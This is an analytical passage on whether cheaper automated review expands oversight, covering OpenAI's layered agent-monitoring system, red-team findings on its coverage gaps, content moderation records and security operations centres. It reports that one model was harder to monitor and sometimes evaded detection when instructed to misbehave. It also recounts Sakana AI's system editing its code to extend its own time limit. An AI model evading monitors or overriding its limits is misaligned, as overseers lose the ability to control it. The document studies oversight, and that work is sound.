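Independent research gives some idea of what reviewers do with agents' work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% went in without further changes, and the other 45% needed revision first. These figures don't measure review coverage, because an unchanged pull request may have had a careful reader who found nothing wrong, or no reader at all.

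Some evidence also suggests that review is becoming the slow step. Faros AI, which sells analytics software to engineering managers, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times. The company has a commercial interest in these findings, and the teams chose how much AI to use, so AI may not explain the differences. The longer review times could mean that reviewers are spending more time on each change, in which case total human oversight has grown a great deal. They could also mean that changes are waiting longer in a queue while each one gets the same attention or less. Separating the two requires records of when a reviewer opened the change and how long they spent on it.

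Organisations that want to expand review will eventually need more people who can do it. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Wilmers and colleagues found that managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, which reviewers of agents need. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. Catalini and colleagues predicted the same loss of future verifiers in their model. Anthropic's hiring over little more than a year can't confirm this prediction, because a single firm, unlike the whole industry, can recruit experienced people from elsewhere.

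## What companies report about monitoring their own agents

Engineers at Anthropic could read only about 9% of what their agents write, so only software could check the rest. In 2026, OpenAI published several accounts of the software that monitors agents inside the company. These accounts are the best evidence that cheaper checks expand oversight, because the monitors they describe examine activity that no human team could read.

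### How OpenAI watches its agents

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on their reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The monitoring didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI expanded it after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in its research systems, and after early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

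OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, which works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If a detector picks up something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful and more expensive AI investigators. These read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, looking for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
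3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing.
4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An October account, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), lists four automated layers before any human response.

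OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing as running it. Suppose an agent costs $10 per million tokens to run. Monitoring it would then cost $2, enough to pay a reviewer for two minutes at $60 an hour. At 250 words a minute, the reviewer could read about 670 of the million tokens, or one in 1,500, while automated detectors run on all of them. Detectors are much cruder than a human reader, but without them the remaining tokens would realistically go unread.

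If the cost stays at 20%, machine monitoring grows in proportion to the agents and doesn't thin out. Even if monitoring became free, a company with a fixed computing budget could run only 20% more agents, which limits the rebound from lower computing costs alone. Growth much beyond that would have to come from cheaper models, bigger budgets or the human time that monitors save.

### How much reaches a person

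The August account doesn't give the number of actions that the monitors scanned, flagged or passed to people, so readers can't calculate the share that people see. The 30-minute limit does allow a rough upper bound. A single response team that worked around the clock and took the full 30 minutes over each alert could handle 48 alerts a day. If the company's agents took a million actions a day (an invented figure), the team could handle at most one alert for about every 21,000 actions. If the number of agents doubled and the team didn't grow, it could handle at most one for about every 42,000.

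Under OpenAI's rule, staff are supposed to pause any work they can't clear in time, so a shortage of human attention should slow the agents down. This is a form of mandatory review, but it covers only the highest-priority alerts. Some of the people who decide whether to pause the work come from the research teams, which presumably want it finished.

The alerts also arrive late. An agent may keep acting during the two half-hours, and an agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 360 in that hour. Auto mode checks a command before it runs, but OpenAI's system may find a harmful action too late to prevent it, so the two systems' catch rates wouldn't mean the same thing.

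### Gaps in coverage

In the summer of 2026, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's agent monitoring, and the company has since expanded that coverage. The testers spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code and documentation, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored.

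*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that an estimated 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that ran on strong models through another internal route, the estimate was between 75% and 94%, with considerable uncertainty in both directions.

These gaps matter more than they may seem to. Suppose a monitor catches 89% of the harmful actions it sees, as Anthropic's did in its experiment, and examines all eligible traffic. If harmful actions are equally common in the traffic it doesn't see, its overall catch rate is 89% multiplied by the share of traffic that is eligible.

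| Share of traffic covered | Overall catch rate | Missed per 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67% | 333 |
| 94% | 84% | 163 |
| 99.2% | 88% | 117 |

Raising coverage from 75% to 99.2% would cut misses by about two thirds without any improvement in the monitor. At 99.2%, nearly all the remaining misses are actions that the monitor examined and passed, so further progress would require a better monitor. The table shows only averages, so it understates the damage from gaps in coverage if an agent behaves worse where it isn't monitored.

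OpenAI's current rules are broader, requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for every other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that similar monitoring extends to customers' use of Astra with tools and takes significant computing power. For many of those customers' agents, this probably adds to whatever checks the customer already does.

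### Fewer flags from a better model

The system card also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags that reach people fell by the same proportion in real use, OpenAI could run twice as many agents with the same number of people answering alerts. Each alert would get as much attention as before, but human attention per action would halve.

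Whether that would be safe depends on why the flags fell, since there would be fewer flags if the agents misbehaved less or if the monitor caught a smaller share of their misbehaviour. OpenAI believes that Astra behaves better than Sol, and its other tests support this. But it also found that Astra is harder to monitor and sometimes went undetected when testers instructed it to misbehave. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 60% of Astra's (invented rates), half as many flags per agent would mean a third less misbehaviour per agent. With twice as many agents, total misbehaviour would then rise by a third, and the monitor would miss more than two and a half times as much as before.

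### Slowing down to keep up

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are some of the better evidence that companies don't always use cheaper oversight to run more agents. In July, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. In August, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and widened its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also paused work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements, and moved safety research to the new systems first.

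These decisions reduced the number of agent actions and increased machine oversight per action. But they followed a public incident and a warning about dangerous capabilities, so they are better evidence of how a company may act when alarmed than of how it normally acts. OpenAI also described the slowdown as temporary. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which it says will let its safeguards keep pace with more capable models. Under that plan, total oversight could keep rising while the human part shrank.

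OpenAI also had little human review to cut, because nobody could have read most of this activity. The monitors therefore mainly added checks. The August account doesn't report whether developers now watch their own agents less closely because they know a monitor is running.

### Surveys of agent users

Most organisations that use agents don't build monitoring systems of this kind. Two surveys from 2026 give some idea of what they do, though both come from companies with a commercial interest in the answers.

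Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers in 177 countries. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60% said their agents couldn't make unapproved changes to systems. Stack Overflow's business depends on programmers' expertise staying valuable, so it has some reason to emphasise human involvement.

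These results fit an expansion of total human oversight. Suppose each daily user spends ten minutes a day supervising agents. As the share of daily users rose from 14% to 37%, total supervision would have grown 2.6-fold, mostly because people who had no agents a year ago now supervise some. But if each user's agents also took three times as many actions, attention per action would have fallen by two thirds. The survey measures how many people use agents, not how many actions those agents take, which could have grown much faster.

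"Human intervention" is also a vague term. Someone who approves every command without reading it can truthfully say that agents never finish a task alone. So the 63% is evidence that people are present, but it gives little indication of how many faults they would catch.

In the survey, the share of respondents who saw cost as an obstacle to using agents fell from 53% to 38%, while 82% worried about accuracy and 77% about security and privacy. Distrust may therefore limit agent use more than cost does. If so, a cheaper monitor will increase agent use mainly by making people more willing to let agents work on their own. Some of that growth would be wider permissions for existing agents, which would not show up in a count of agents.

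The second survey, the *2026 Splunk State of Observability*, is less reassuring. Cisco published it, and its subsidiary Splunk sells software for monitoring computer systems, so both profit when customers believe their monitoring is inadequate. The survey covered 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that another team was responsible for it.

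Also, 85% of respondents thought it important to be able to see when AI systems hallucinate, or make things up, but only 58% said their organisation could monitor this effectively. So at least 27% wanted this oversight and didn't think they had it. This resembles what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, but it rests on people's opinions of their own organisations. Some of the 58% may also work at organisations that have good monitoring tools but don't check them.

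According to Palmer's headline, oversight is struggling to keep pace with the spread of agents. The survey's figures don't establish this, because a single survey can show a gap but not whether it is growing or shrinking.

The two surveys can both be right, because an organisation can require approval for every system change and still have nobody responsible for noticing that an agent has been giving wrong answers for a month. The developer who started the agent also tends to be the one who approves its changes, while monitoring tends to go without being clearly assigned to software engineering, infrastructure or security.

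AI also created checking work for some of the Splunk respondents. Although 86% said AI had helped them detect IT or security problems faster, 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve. A main complaint was the extra time it took to check whether information from an agent was right.

### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes this checking in more detail, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, can do ordinary laboratory work in a way that scientists would accept. The tasks include running an analysis, drawing a plot and updating a file of results.

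The team sets the task and the criteria in advance, runs the agents without watching them work, and afterwards examines their outputs, logs and failures. Sometimes an agent seemed to have completed a task, and only closer inspection showed that it had taken a shortcut or lined up the data wrongly. In other cases people were at fault, because their reference answer was wrong or their instructions had changed what the task tested.

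Passi and Singh use an example from another group to show why checking only the final output isn't enough. In 2024 Sakana AI built a system to automate scientific research and limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results would have had no reason to object.

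This laboratory divides the work differently from OpenAI. Its scientists decide in advance what counts as acceptable and can reuse those criteria for every run of a task, so setting them takes less effort per run as the number of runs grows. The effort of reading the logs doesn't fall in the same way, because each run produces new ones. If the team doubled its runs without spending more time on the logs, it would still apply the criteria to every run but would find a smaller share of the faults nobody had anticipated.

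The laboratory is also unusually favourable to oversight, because the purpose of the project is to find agents' mistakes. In a laboratory that used agents to finish papers sooner, time spent on logs would take time away from the next experiment. Passi and Singh argue that organisations should assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to act on what they find, because people who lack these take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. Like Bastani and Cachon, they expect more reliable agents to be harder to oversee. We can't tell from a single laboratory how common any of this is.

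### What self-reports leave out

None of these sources directly measures what organisations do with the review time they save. Survey respondents would struggle to say, because few people count their agents' actions, and without that count they can't work out their attention per action. A developer who remembers spending about an hour on review spent an average of 12 seconds on each action if there were 300, and just over one second if there were 3,000. Researchers could make surveys more useful by asking about the last working day, including how many agents ran and how many requests the person refused, and then checking a sample of answers against the logs.

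Companies have the logs and choose what to release. The results of the METR and Redwood exercise went to OpenAI in a 61-page internal report, and the public got a much shorter account. According to Cross, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the testers haven't verified this.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, commits the company to a process for disclosing worrying behaviour by its models. The framework is voluntary, and it came with six reports from the previous six months. Readers can't calculate a rate from these reports without knowing how many actions the company examined or how many similar cases it left out. A company that checks its models more thoroughly might well publish more reports, and so seem less safe than one that does little checking.

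Companies' reports would be much more informative if they included four monthly figures: the number of agent actions, the share of those actions that monitors checked, the number of alerts that reached people, and the hours people spent on those alerts. With these figures for two different months, outsiders could calculate whether total human review had grown and whether attention per action had fallen. To learn how many harmful actions got through, they would also need the results of tests with planted faults.

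## Content moderation records

Social media companies must publish much of what AI companies keep private. The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report twice a year on how many moderation decisions they make, how far they automate them, how many moderators they employ and how many users appeal. Platforms also began automating moderation long before anyone ran AI agents. According to the original figures for early 2019 in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, software was the first to flag 99.3% of the comments YouTube removed.

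A post on a platform corresponds to an agent's action, and the moderation software to an automated monitor. The reports mostly count decisions to remove or restrict something, which affect a small fraction of all posts, so decisions per moderator don't measure human attention per post.

### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the system worked in the first half of 2025:

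1. Software limits how fast an account can post, which stops some bots. It also removes near-copies of links, images and videos that Meta has already judged to break its rules.
2. AI models estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. They then leave it alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a person.
3. Moderators work through a queue of posts chosen by the software and posts reported by users. The software puts the most severe, fastest-spreading and most probable violations first.
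4. Users can appeal if Meta removes their post, or if it rejects their report about someone else's.

Moderators' decisions also serve as training data for the software.

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in those six months, and software alone removed 81% of them. The share was 99% for spam and 94% for nudity, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for threats and incitement, categories where the meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. Users appealed 2.25 million removals, and Meta restored 786,034 posts, about 35%. It restored 55% of the appealed nudity removals and 17% of the appealed bullying removals. We would expect this gap if software made more of the obvious mistakes, though the two categories differ in more than how often software decides.

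Those appeals measure false alarms. The report's nearest figure for misses is complaints from people whose reports Meta had rejected. Meta received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary posts and removed 190,252 posts as a result. These removals include only the misses that somebody reported and then complained about.

### Decisions per moderator

Platforms have had to use a common template since July 2025, so the first comparable reports cover the second half of that year. Two 2026 studies have analysed them: *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, and *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. The table combines the studies' figures with Meta's earlier report and later numbers from the trade press. All the figures cover only the EU.

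| Platform and half-year | Decisions | Fully automated | Moderators | Decisions per moderator | Appeals | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, first half of 2025 | 154 million | 91% | 7,932 | 19,400 | 6.7 million | 27% |
| Facebook, second half of 2025 | 172 million | – | about 7,700 | 22,300 | 6.5 million | 30% |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 112 million | 93.8% | 3,674 | 30,500 | 15.1 million | 46% |
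| TikTok, first half of 2026 | 104 million | 94.1% | 3,738 | 27,800 | – | – |

The Facebook and TikTok rows are not comparable. Facebook's decisions include closed accounts, which made up 71% of the total in the first half of 2025, so a wave of fake accounts can change the total substantially. The first Facebook row also leaves out advertisements, which Meta reports jointly with Instagram. TikTok's decisions include only removals, while its appeals also cover milder measures, such as hiding a video from recommendations.

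Facebook's moderators also work on Instagram. Including Instagram's 56 million decisions in the second half of 2025 raises the load to about 29,600 decisions per moderator. About two thirds of the 7,932 moderators speak Spanish or Portuguese, and Meta's teams in those languages serve the whole world, so fewer than 7,932 are available for European posts.

Coverage had little room to rise over this period, because the software already ran routinely on posts, comments and photos. Human attention per decision probably fell at Facebook. Decisions per moderator rose by 15%, leaving 13% less time for each decision if moderators worked the same hours, though the new template may account for some of the rise. At TikTok, removals per moderator fell by 9% between the two half-years, so attention per removal recovered slightly after the much larger staff cuts described below.

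These averages don't show how the attention is distributed. Moderators decided only about 6.9 million of TikTok's removals in the second half of 2025, which is roughly 1,900 each, or about 15 per working day. They also handled appeals and reviewed posts that they left up.

Human attention per post is far lower. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Meta has about 40,000 people working on safety and security. Even if all of them spent 500 hours a quarter reviewing posts, they could give each of 200 billion posts only 0.36 seconds.

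Near-total coverage also doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. In the new template, platforms report their software's recall, or catch rate, which is the share of violations it detects on its own. Trujillo and colleagues list 52% for Facebook, 73% for Instagram and 94% for TikTok. But YouTube gave 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements, so the companies almost certainly aren't all measuring the same thing.

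The number of decisions is uncertain too. The DSA requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for each restriction to a public database, and the totals there should roughly match the platforms' own reports. For the second half of 2025, the database lists 169 million decisions that TikTok made on its own initiative, TikTok's report lists 259 million, and the Danish centre's monthly rate implies about 313 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Any estimate of decisions per moderator could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, and changes within one company's own reports are safer evidence than comparisons between companies.

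### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020, YouTube suddenly lost much of its human review because of the pandemic. Normally, its software flags videos and people decide whether to remove them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* notes that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

With fewer reviewers, YouTube let the software remove videos without a human check and accepted more wrongful removals. The alternative, which resembles mandatory review, was to remove only as many videos as the remaining staff could check. That would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

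| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | under 5.7 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The counts of appeals and reinstatements come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the extremism counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

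Reinstatements rose about fourfold, much faster than removals, so the missing reviewers had mainly protected users from false alarms, as the second stage of Claude Code's classifier does.

Nobody knows how many of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes. Users appealed fewer than 3% of them, and those who knew they had broken the rules had little reason to appeal, so the 50% success rate among appeals can't be applied to the rest. YouTube assigned extra resources to appeals and mostly didn't issue strikes, its formal penalties, for removals that no person had checked. Some human review therefore moved from before removal to after it, when there were far fewer cases to review.

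The size of the increase depends on the starting point. Removals more than doubled from the previous quarter but rose only 27% from the same quarter of 2019, for which Neowin reports 8,988,500. People stuck at home may also have uploaded more videos, or different kinds.

YouTube planned to send its returning reviewers to the areas where they would matter most. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculates that 27% of appeals in the EU succeeded at least partly in the second half of 2025, close to the 25% from before the pandemic. That would fit a return of human checks, but the earlier figure is worldwide, and YouTube had five years to improve its software in between.

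The episode is a natural experiment in losing human reviewers while automated review continues. It differs from a case where machine review becomes cheaper, because there the company chooses how many human reviewers to keep.

### Cuts at Meta and TikTok

TikTok cut its moderators in the EU from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%, according to Drecksler (2026). The number had already dropped to 5,807 by December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The latest figure includes 64 moderators added since the second half of 2025, so the decline has at least paused.

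Moderator numbers fell more steeply than average for some languages. TikTok had 27 Danish-speaking moderators in 2023 and 11 in late 2025. The Danish centre finds this especially worrying because it estimates that children and teenagers account for 43% of the time Danes spend on the app. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators.

According to the trade site Social Media Today, TikTok claims that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, which implies that 2.4% were wrong. But users won about 6.9 million appeals in that period, equal to 2.7% of the 259 million decisions TikTok reported. Both rates could be right only if nearly everyone affected by a mistake appealed, or if TikTok reversed many correct decisions. Appeals also cover decisions made by people, so the comparison casts doubt on TikTok's accuracy figure but doesn't disprove it.

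Meta, by contrast, changed its content policies in January 2025 and began to use automated enforcement more narrowly, to reduce wrongful removals. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025. The Danish centre cites this result and connects it to the new policies.

By Meta's own measure, more than 87% of Instagram removals worldwide were correct in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at about 92% on Instagram and about 91% on Facebook. A platform can raise this percentage by removing only the most obvious violations, so the percentage doesn't measure the violations it leaves up.

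Meta's estimates of how common violating content is on its platforms are more useful for that. They stayed steady in most categories between late 2025 and mid-2026. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events. If these estimates are right, there was no general increase in misses during that period. They can't show what happened in the first months after the policy change, when most of the effect should have appeared.

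Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderators then fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 during 2026, or 23%, and connects this to Meta's stated plans to replace human moderators with AI. If the number of decisions on the two platforms had stayed at its late-2025 level, there would have been about 38,600 decisions per remaining moderator in half a year, up from 29,600.

According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Users choose which decisions to challenge, so these rates don't describe ordinary decisions, but they do show that many mistakes go uncorrected until someone appeals. For Facebook, the dispute bodies reversed 295 of 491 decisions,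 but Meta implemented the outcome in only 32% of disputes.

### How much cheaper review explains

Cheap machine review makes moderation on this scale possible. In the first half of 2026, TikTok's moderators each decided about 1,640 removals. At that rate, the company would have needed about 63,000 moderators to make all 104 million decisions by hand, 17 times as many as it had. Rather than hire that many, it would surely have checked far fewer posts. Measured by coverage, cheaper checks have greatly expanded oversight.

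The recent cuts are harder to attribute to cheaper review. Staff cuts explain most of the fall in TikTok's moderators per EU user, and user growth explains only a small part. The platform had 135.9 million EU users in October 2023 and 178 million in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and 189 million in the first half of 2026. If it had between 135.9 and 178 million users in October 2024, it had 36 to 47 moderators per million users then, compared with 20 now. The staff cuts alone would have lowered the ratio to between 21 and 28.

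Cheaper review would lead to job cuts through a company's wish to save money, since it can dismiss moderators more easily when software can do their work. Saving money is often offered as a rival explanation, but it is one only if TikTok would have dismissed the same people with worse software and let more violations through. The steady automated share, 93.8% and then 94.1%, fits the view that software has absorbed the work, but both figures come from after the cuts. The share from before the cuts would be much more informative.

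Moderation on Instagram fell by 74% before the 2026 staff cuts, mainly because of a decision about which posts to police. This is the clearest evidence that machines didn't simply replace people. If cheaper software had taken over the moderators' work, automated decisions should have held steady or increased. Cheaper review can't explain the decision to change what was policed, but it may well have contributed to the later staff cuts, as Meta's plans suggest.

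Researchers could test this more directly by comparing languages. Under the new template, companies are supposed to report both the number of moderators and the accuracy of their software for each language. If better software causes the cuts, companies should have cut moderators most in the languages where their software improved most. The data are not yet good enough for this test, because TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported accuracy by country rather than by language, and Pinterest reported no accuracy figures.

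Low reversal rates would be poor evidence of accuracy in such a comparison. In the first half of 2025, Meta reversed 6.3% of Facebook's automated decisions in Irish, a language for which it had no reviewers, and 20.6% in Spanish, for which it had 3,045. Facebook may have made fewer mistakes in Irish, or fewer people may have been able to notice them.

### Posts and agents

Firms decide how many agents to run, but platforms don't decide how much their users post. Cheaper moderation gives hardly anyone a reason to upload another video, so moderation is close to the row of the earlier worked example in which demand doesn't respond to price. For agents, total human hours may therefore fall less than moderation records suggest, and the absolute number of misses may grow more.

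A firm can also pause its agents until its oversight catches up, as OpenAI did with some of its work in 2026. Platforms lack this option in practice. YouTube, for example, could not realistically have suspended uploads until its reviewers came back.

Mistakes also differ in how easy they are to undo. A platform can restore a video it wrongly removed, and removing a harmful one late still prevents further views. Digitalt Ansvar found that platforms took an average of 12 days on TikTok, 16.5 on Facebook and 18 on Snapchat to find and moderate content after upload. A monitor that took 12 days to find a leaked password or a deleted database would be of little use.

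Content moderation and agent monitoring also leave different evidence of their errors. People can complain when their posts are removed, which is why moderation records contain so much about false alarms. An agent that a monitor blocks by mistake will usually try another route, so the error shows up as slower work. Users, journalists and researchers can often see the harmful posts that moderators miss, and can report or count them. Most of what an agent does happens inside a company's own systems, where outsiders cannot find what its monitor missed.

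## Security operations and vulnerability reports

A company can choose how much of its own computer activity to watch, whereas a platform can't choose how much its users post. Large companies usually give this job to a security operations centre, a team that looks for intruders in the company's systems. An intruder may go unnoticed for months.

Sensors on laptops, servers and networks record events such as logins and file transfers, and detection software raises an alert when an event looks suspicious. First-line analysts sort the alerts, close most as harmless and escalate the rest to more experienced investigators. Operations continue even if nobody reads an alert, so this is discretionary review, and cheaper detection can produce more alerts without providing more analysts to read them.

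### How the queue moves

Suppose the sensors at a company's security centre raise 500 alerts a day, and 25 of them deserve investigation (all numbers are invented). Five first-line analysts can each read 100 alerts a day, so they read all 500 and find the 25, which is also the most cases the investigators can take on in a day. The company then buys cheaper sensors and puts them on more of its systems. Alerts rise to 2,000 a day, of which 80 deserve investigation, but the analysts still read only 500. If they can't tell in advance which alerts matter, those 500 will include about 20 of the 80, so the company investigates fewer cases than before even though its sensors detect more.

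It then installs an AI model that reads every alert, closes 1,600 and passes 400 to the analysts, including 60 of the 80 that matter. The analysts can read all 400 with time to spare, but they now send 60 cases a day to investigators who can handle only 25.

| Per day | Original sensors | More sensors | More sensors and automated sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Alerts that analysts read | 500 | 500 | 400 |
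| Alerts that deserve investigation | 25 | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, sent to investigators | 25 | 20 | 60 |
| Investigations | 25 | 20 | 25 |

Automated sorting raised the share of alerts read by a person or software from 25% to 100% and cleared the analysts' queue, but the number of investigations only returned to its original level. Investigators can choose the worst 25 of 60 cases, so they probably stop more serious attacks than before. To investigate all 60, the company would need to retrain some analysts, hire more investigators or automate part of the investigation. Most respondents to the Splunk survey said AI had helped them detect problems faster, but faster detection doesn't help much if the cases then wait for the same few investigators.

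### False alarms

Analysts have complained of too many alerts for decades, largely because attacks are rare. In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson considered a system that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 but wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms will be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000.

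An analyst who sees fifty false alarms for each real one learns to expect the next one to be false. Security researchers call this alert fatigue, and it resembles the approval fatigue of people who supervise agents. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) uses a survey and interviews to show that many of the alarms analysts call false are technically correct. For example, a rule may flag an unusual login by an administrator who is doing her job. A more accurate detector would still raise that alarm, and someone who knows the organisation well would still have to dismiss it.

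### AI assistants in live centres

Microsoft studied incident resolution times at working security operations centres that adopted Security Copilot, its AI assistant for analysts. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at these centres with the change at others over the same period. Adoption was associated with a 30% fall in the average time to resolve an incident. According to the paper, unobserved differences between the centres prevent a firm causal conclusion. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product.

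If the whole fall came from less work per incident, the same staff could resolve about 43% more incidents. In the example above, the investigators could take on about 36 cases a day instead of 25, which would still leave 24 of the 60 waiting. But resolution time also includes time an incident spends in a queue, so a centre could report the same improvement without any change in the attention each incident gets. Faster resolution also doesn't show whether the centre used the time saved to read more alerts, collect more data or employ fewer analysts.

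A 2025 study of what analysts ask a language model to do covered 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 31% of the queries concerned understanding or writing commands and 22% concerned writing or editing text. Each analyst sent only about seven queries a month on average, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, though some analysts became regular users. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes the design and use of another assistant in a working security operations centre, notes that the analysts in the 2025 study made the decisions themselves. The model helped them understand some of the alerts they read, but it wasn't used to select those alerts, and so few queries can't have changed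 their workload much.

People in security operations centres worry about relying too heavily on language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners who had used the models and identified 15 uses for them. The practitioners attributed the tools' limitations less to the models than to their own centres' poor preparation and to human habits that encourage over-reliance.

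### Letting software close alerts

An automated sorter shortens the analyst's queue by closing alerts itself, whereas an assistant leaves the queue as it is. The sorter has to close enough alerts to keep the queue short without dismissing real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) concludes that existing automated approaches have not reliably done both. It tests five kinds of AI agent on alerts from recorded attacks. Each agent starts with one alert, searches a live store of security logs for evidence and decides whether to escalate. The recordings mark which activity belonged to an attack, so the researchers can count what an agent missed, which a working security centre usually can't.

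A test on recorded attacks can't capture how each organisation's priorities change. *REFINE* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu and East China Normal University, argues that these changes gradually leave fixed rules and instructions out of line with what analysts want. For example, an alert about a test server may be trivial until the company starts to keep customer data on it. Baidu's system therefore compares its rules with analysts' decisions and revises the rules where they differ. Its developers evaluated it on four kinds of alert in a real industrial centre.

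Such a system needs people to keep making decisions it can learn from. If analysts read only the alerts the software escalates, they can correct its false alarms but won't see the real attacks among the alerts it closed by mistake. A centre could fix this by having analysts read a random sample of closed alerts, which would use some of the time automation saved.

Security operations centres seldom publish how many alerts come in, how many the software closes and how many hours people spend on the rest. Those figures would show whether AI screening expands their total oversight. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* finds that rigorous evidence on the costs and benefits of language models in these centres is limited. The case for expansion in security operations therefore rests mostly on what the tools could do. The public record on vulnerability reports is much better.

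### A hundred thousand flaws

Security researchers look for flaws in software and report them to the company or volunteers who maintain it, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers use them. Most publicly known flaws get a number in a shared catalogue. AI models have made finding flaws much cheaper. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 numbered flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching.

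Some of the growth may be administrative. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of flaws and attacks, notes that more organisations can now issue the numbers. To avoid unreliable entries, the research organisation Epoch AI looked only at flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. It concluded that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the rise.

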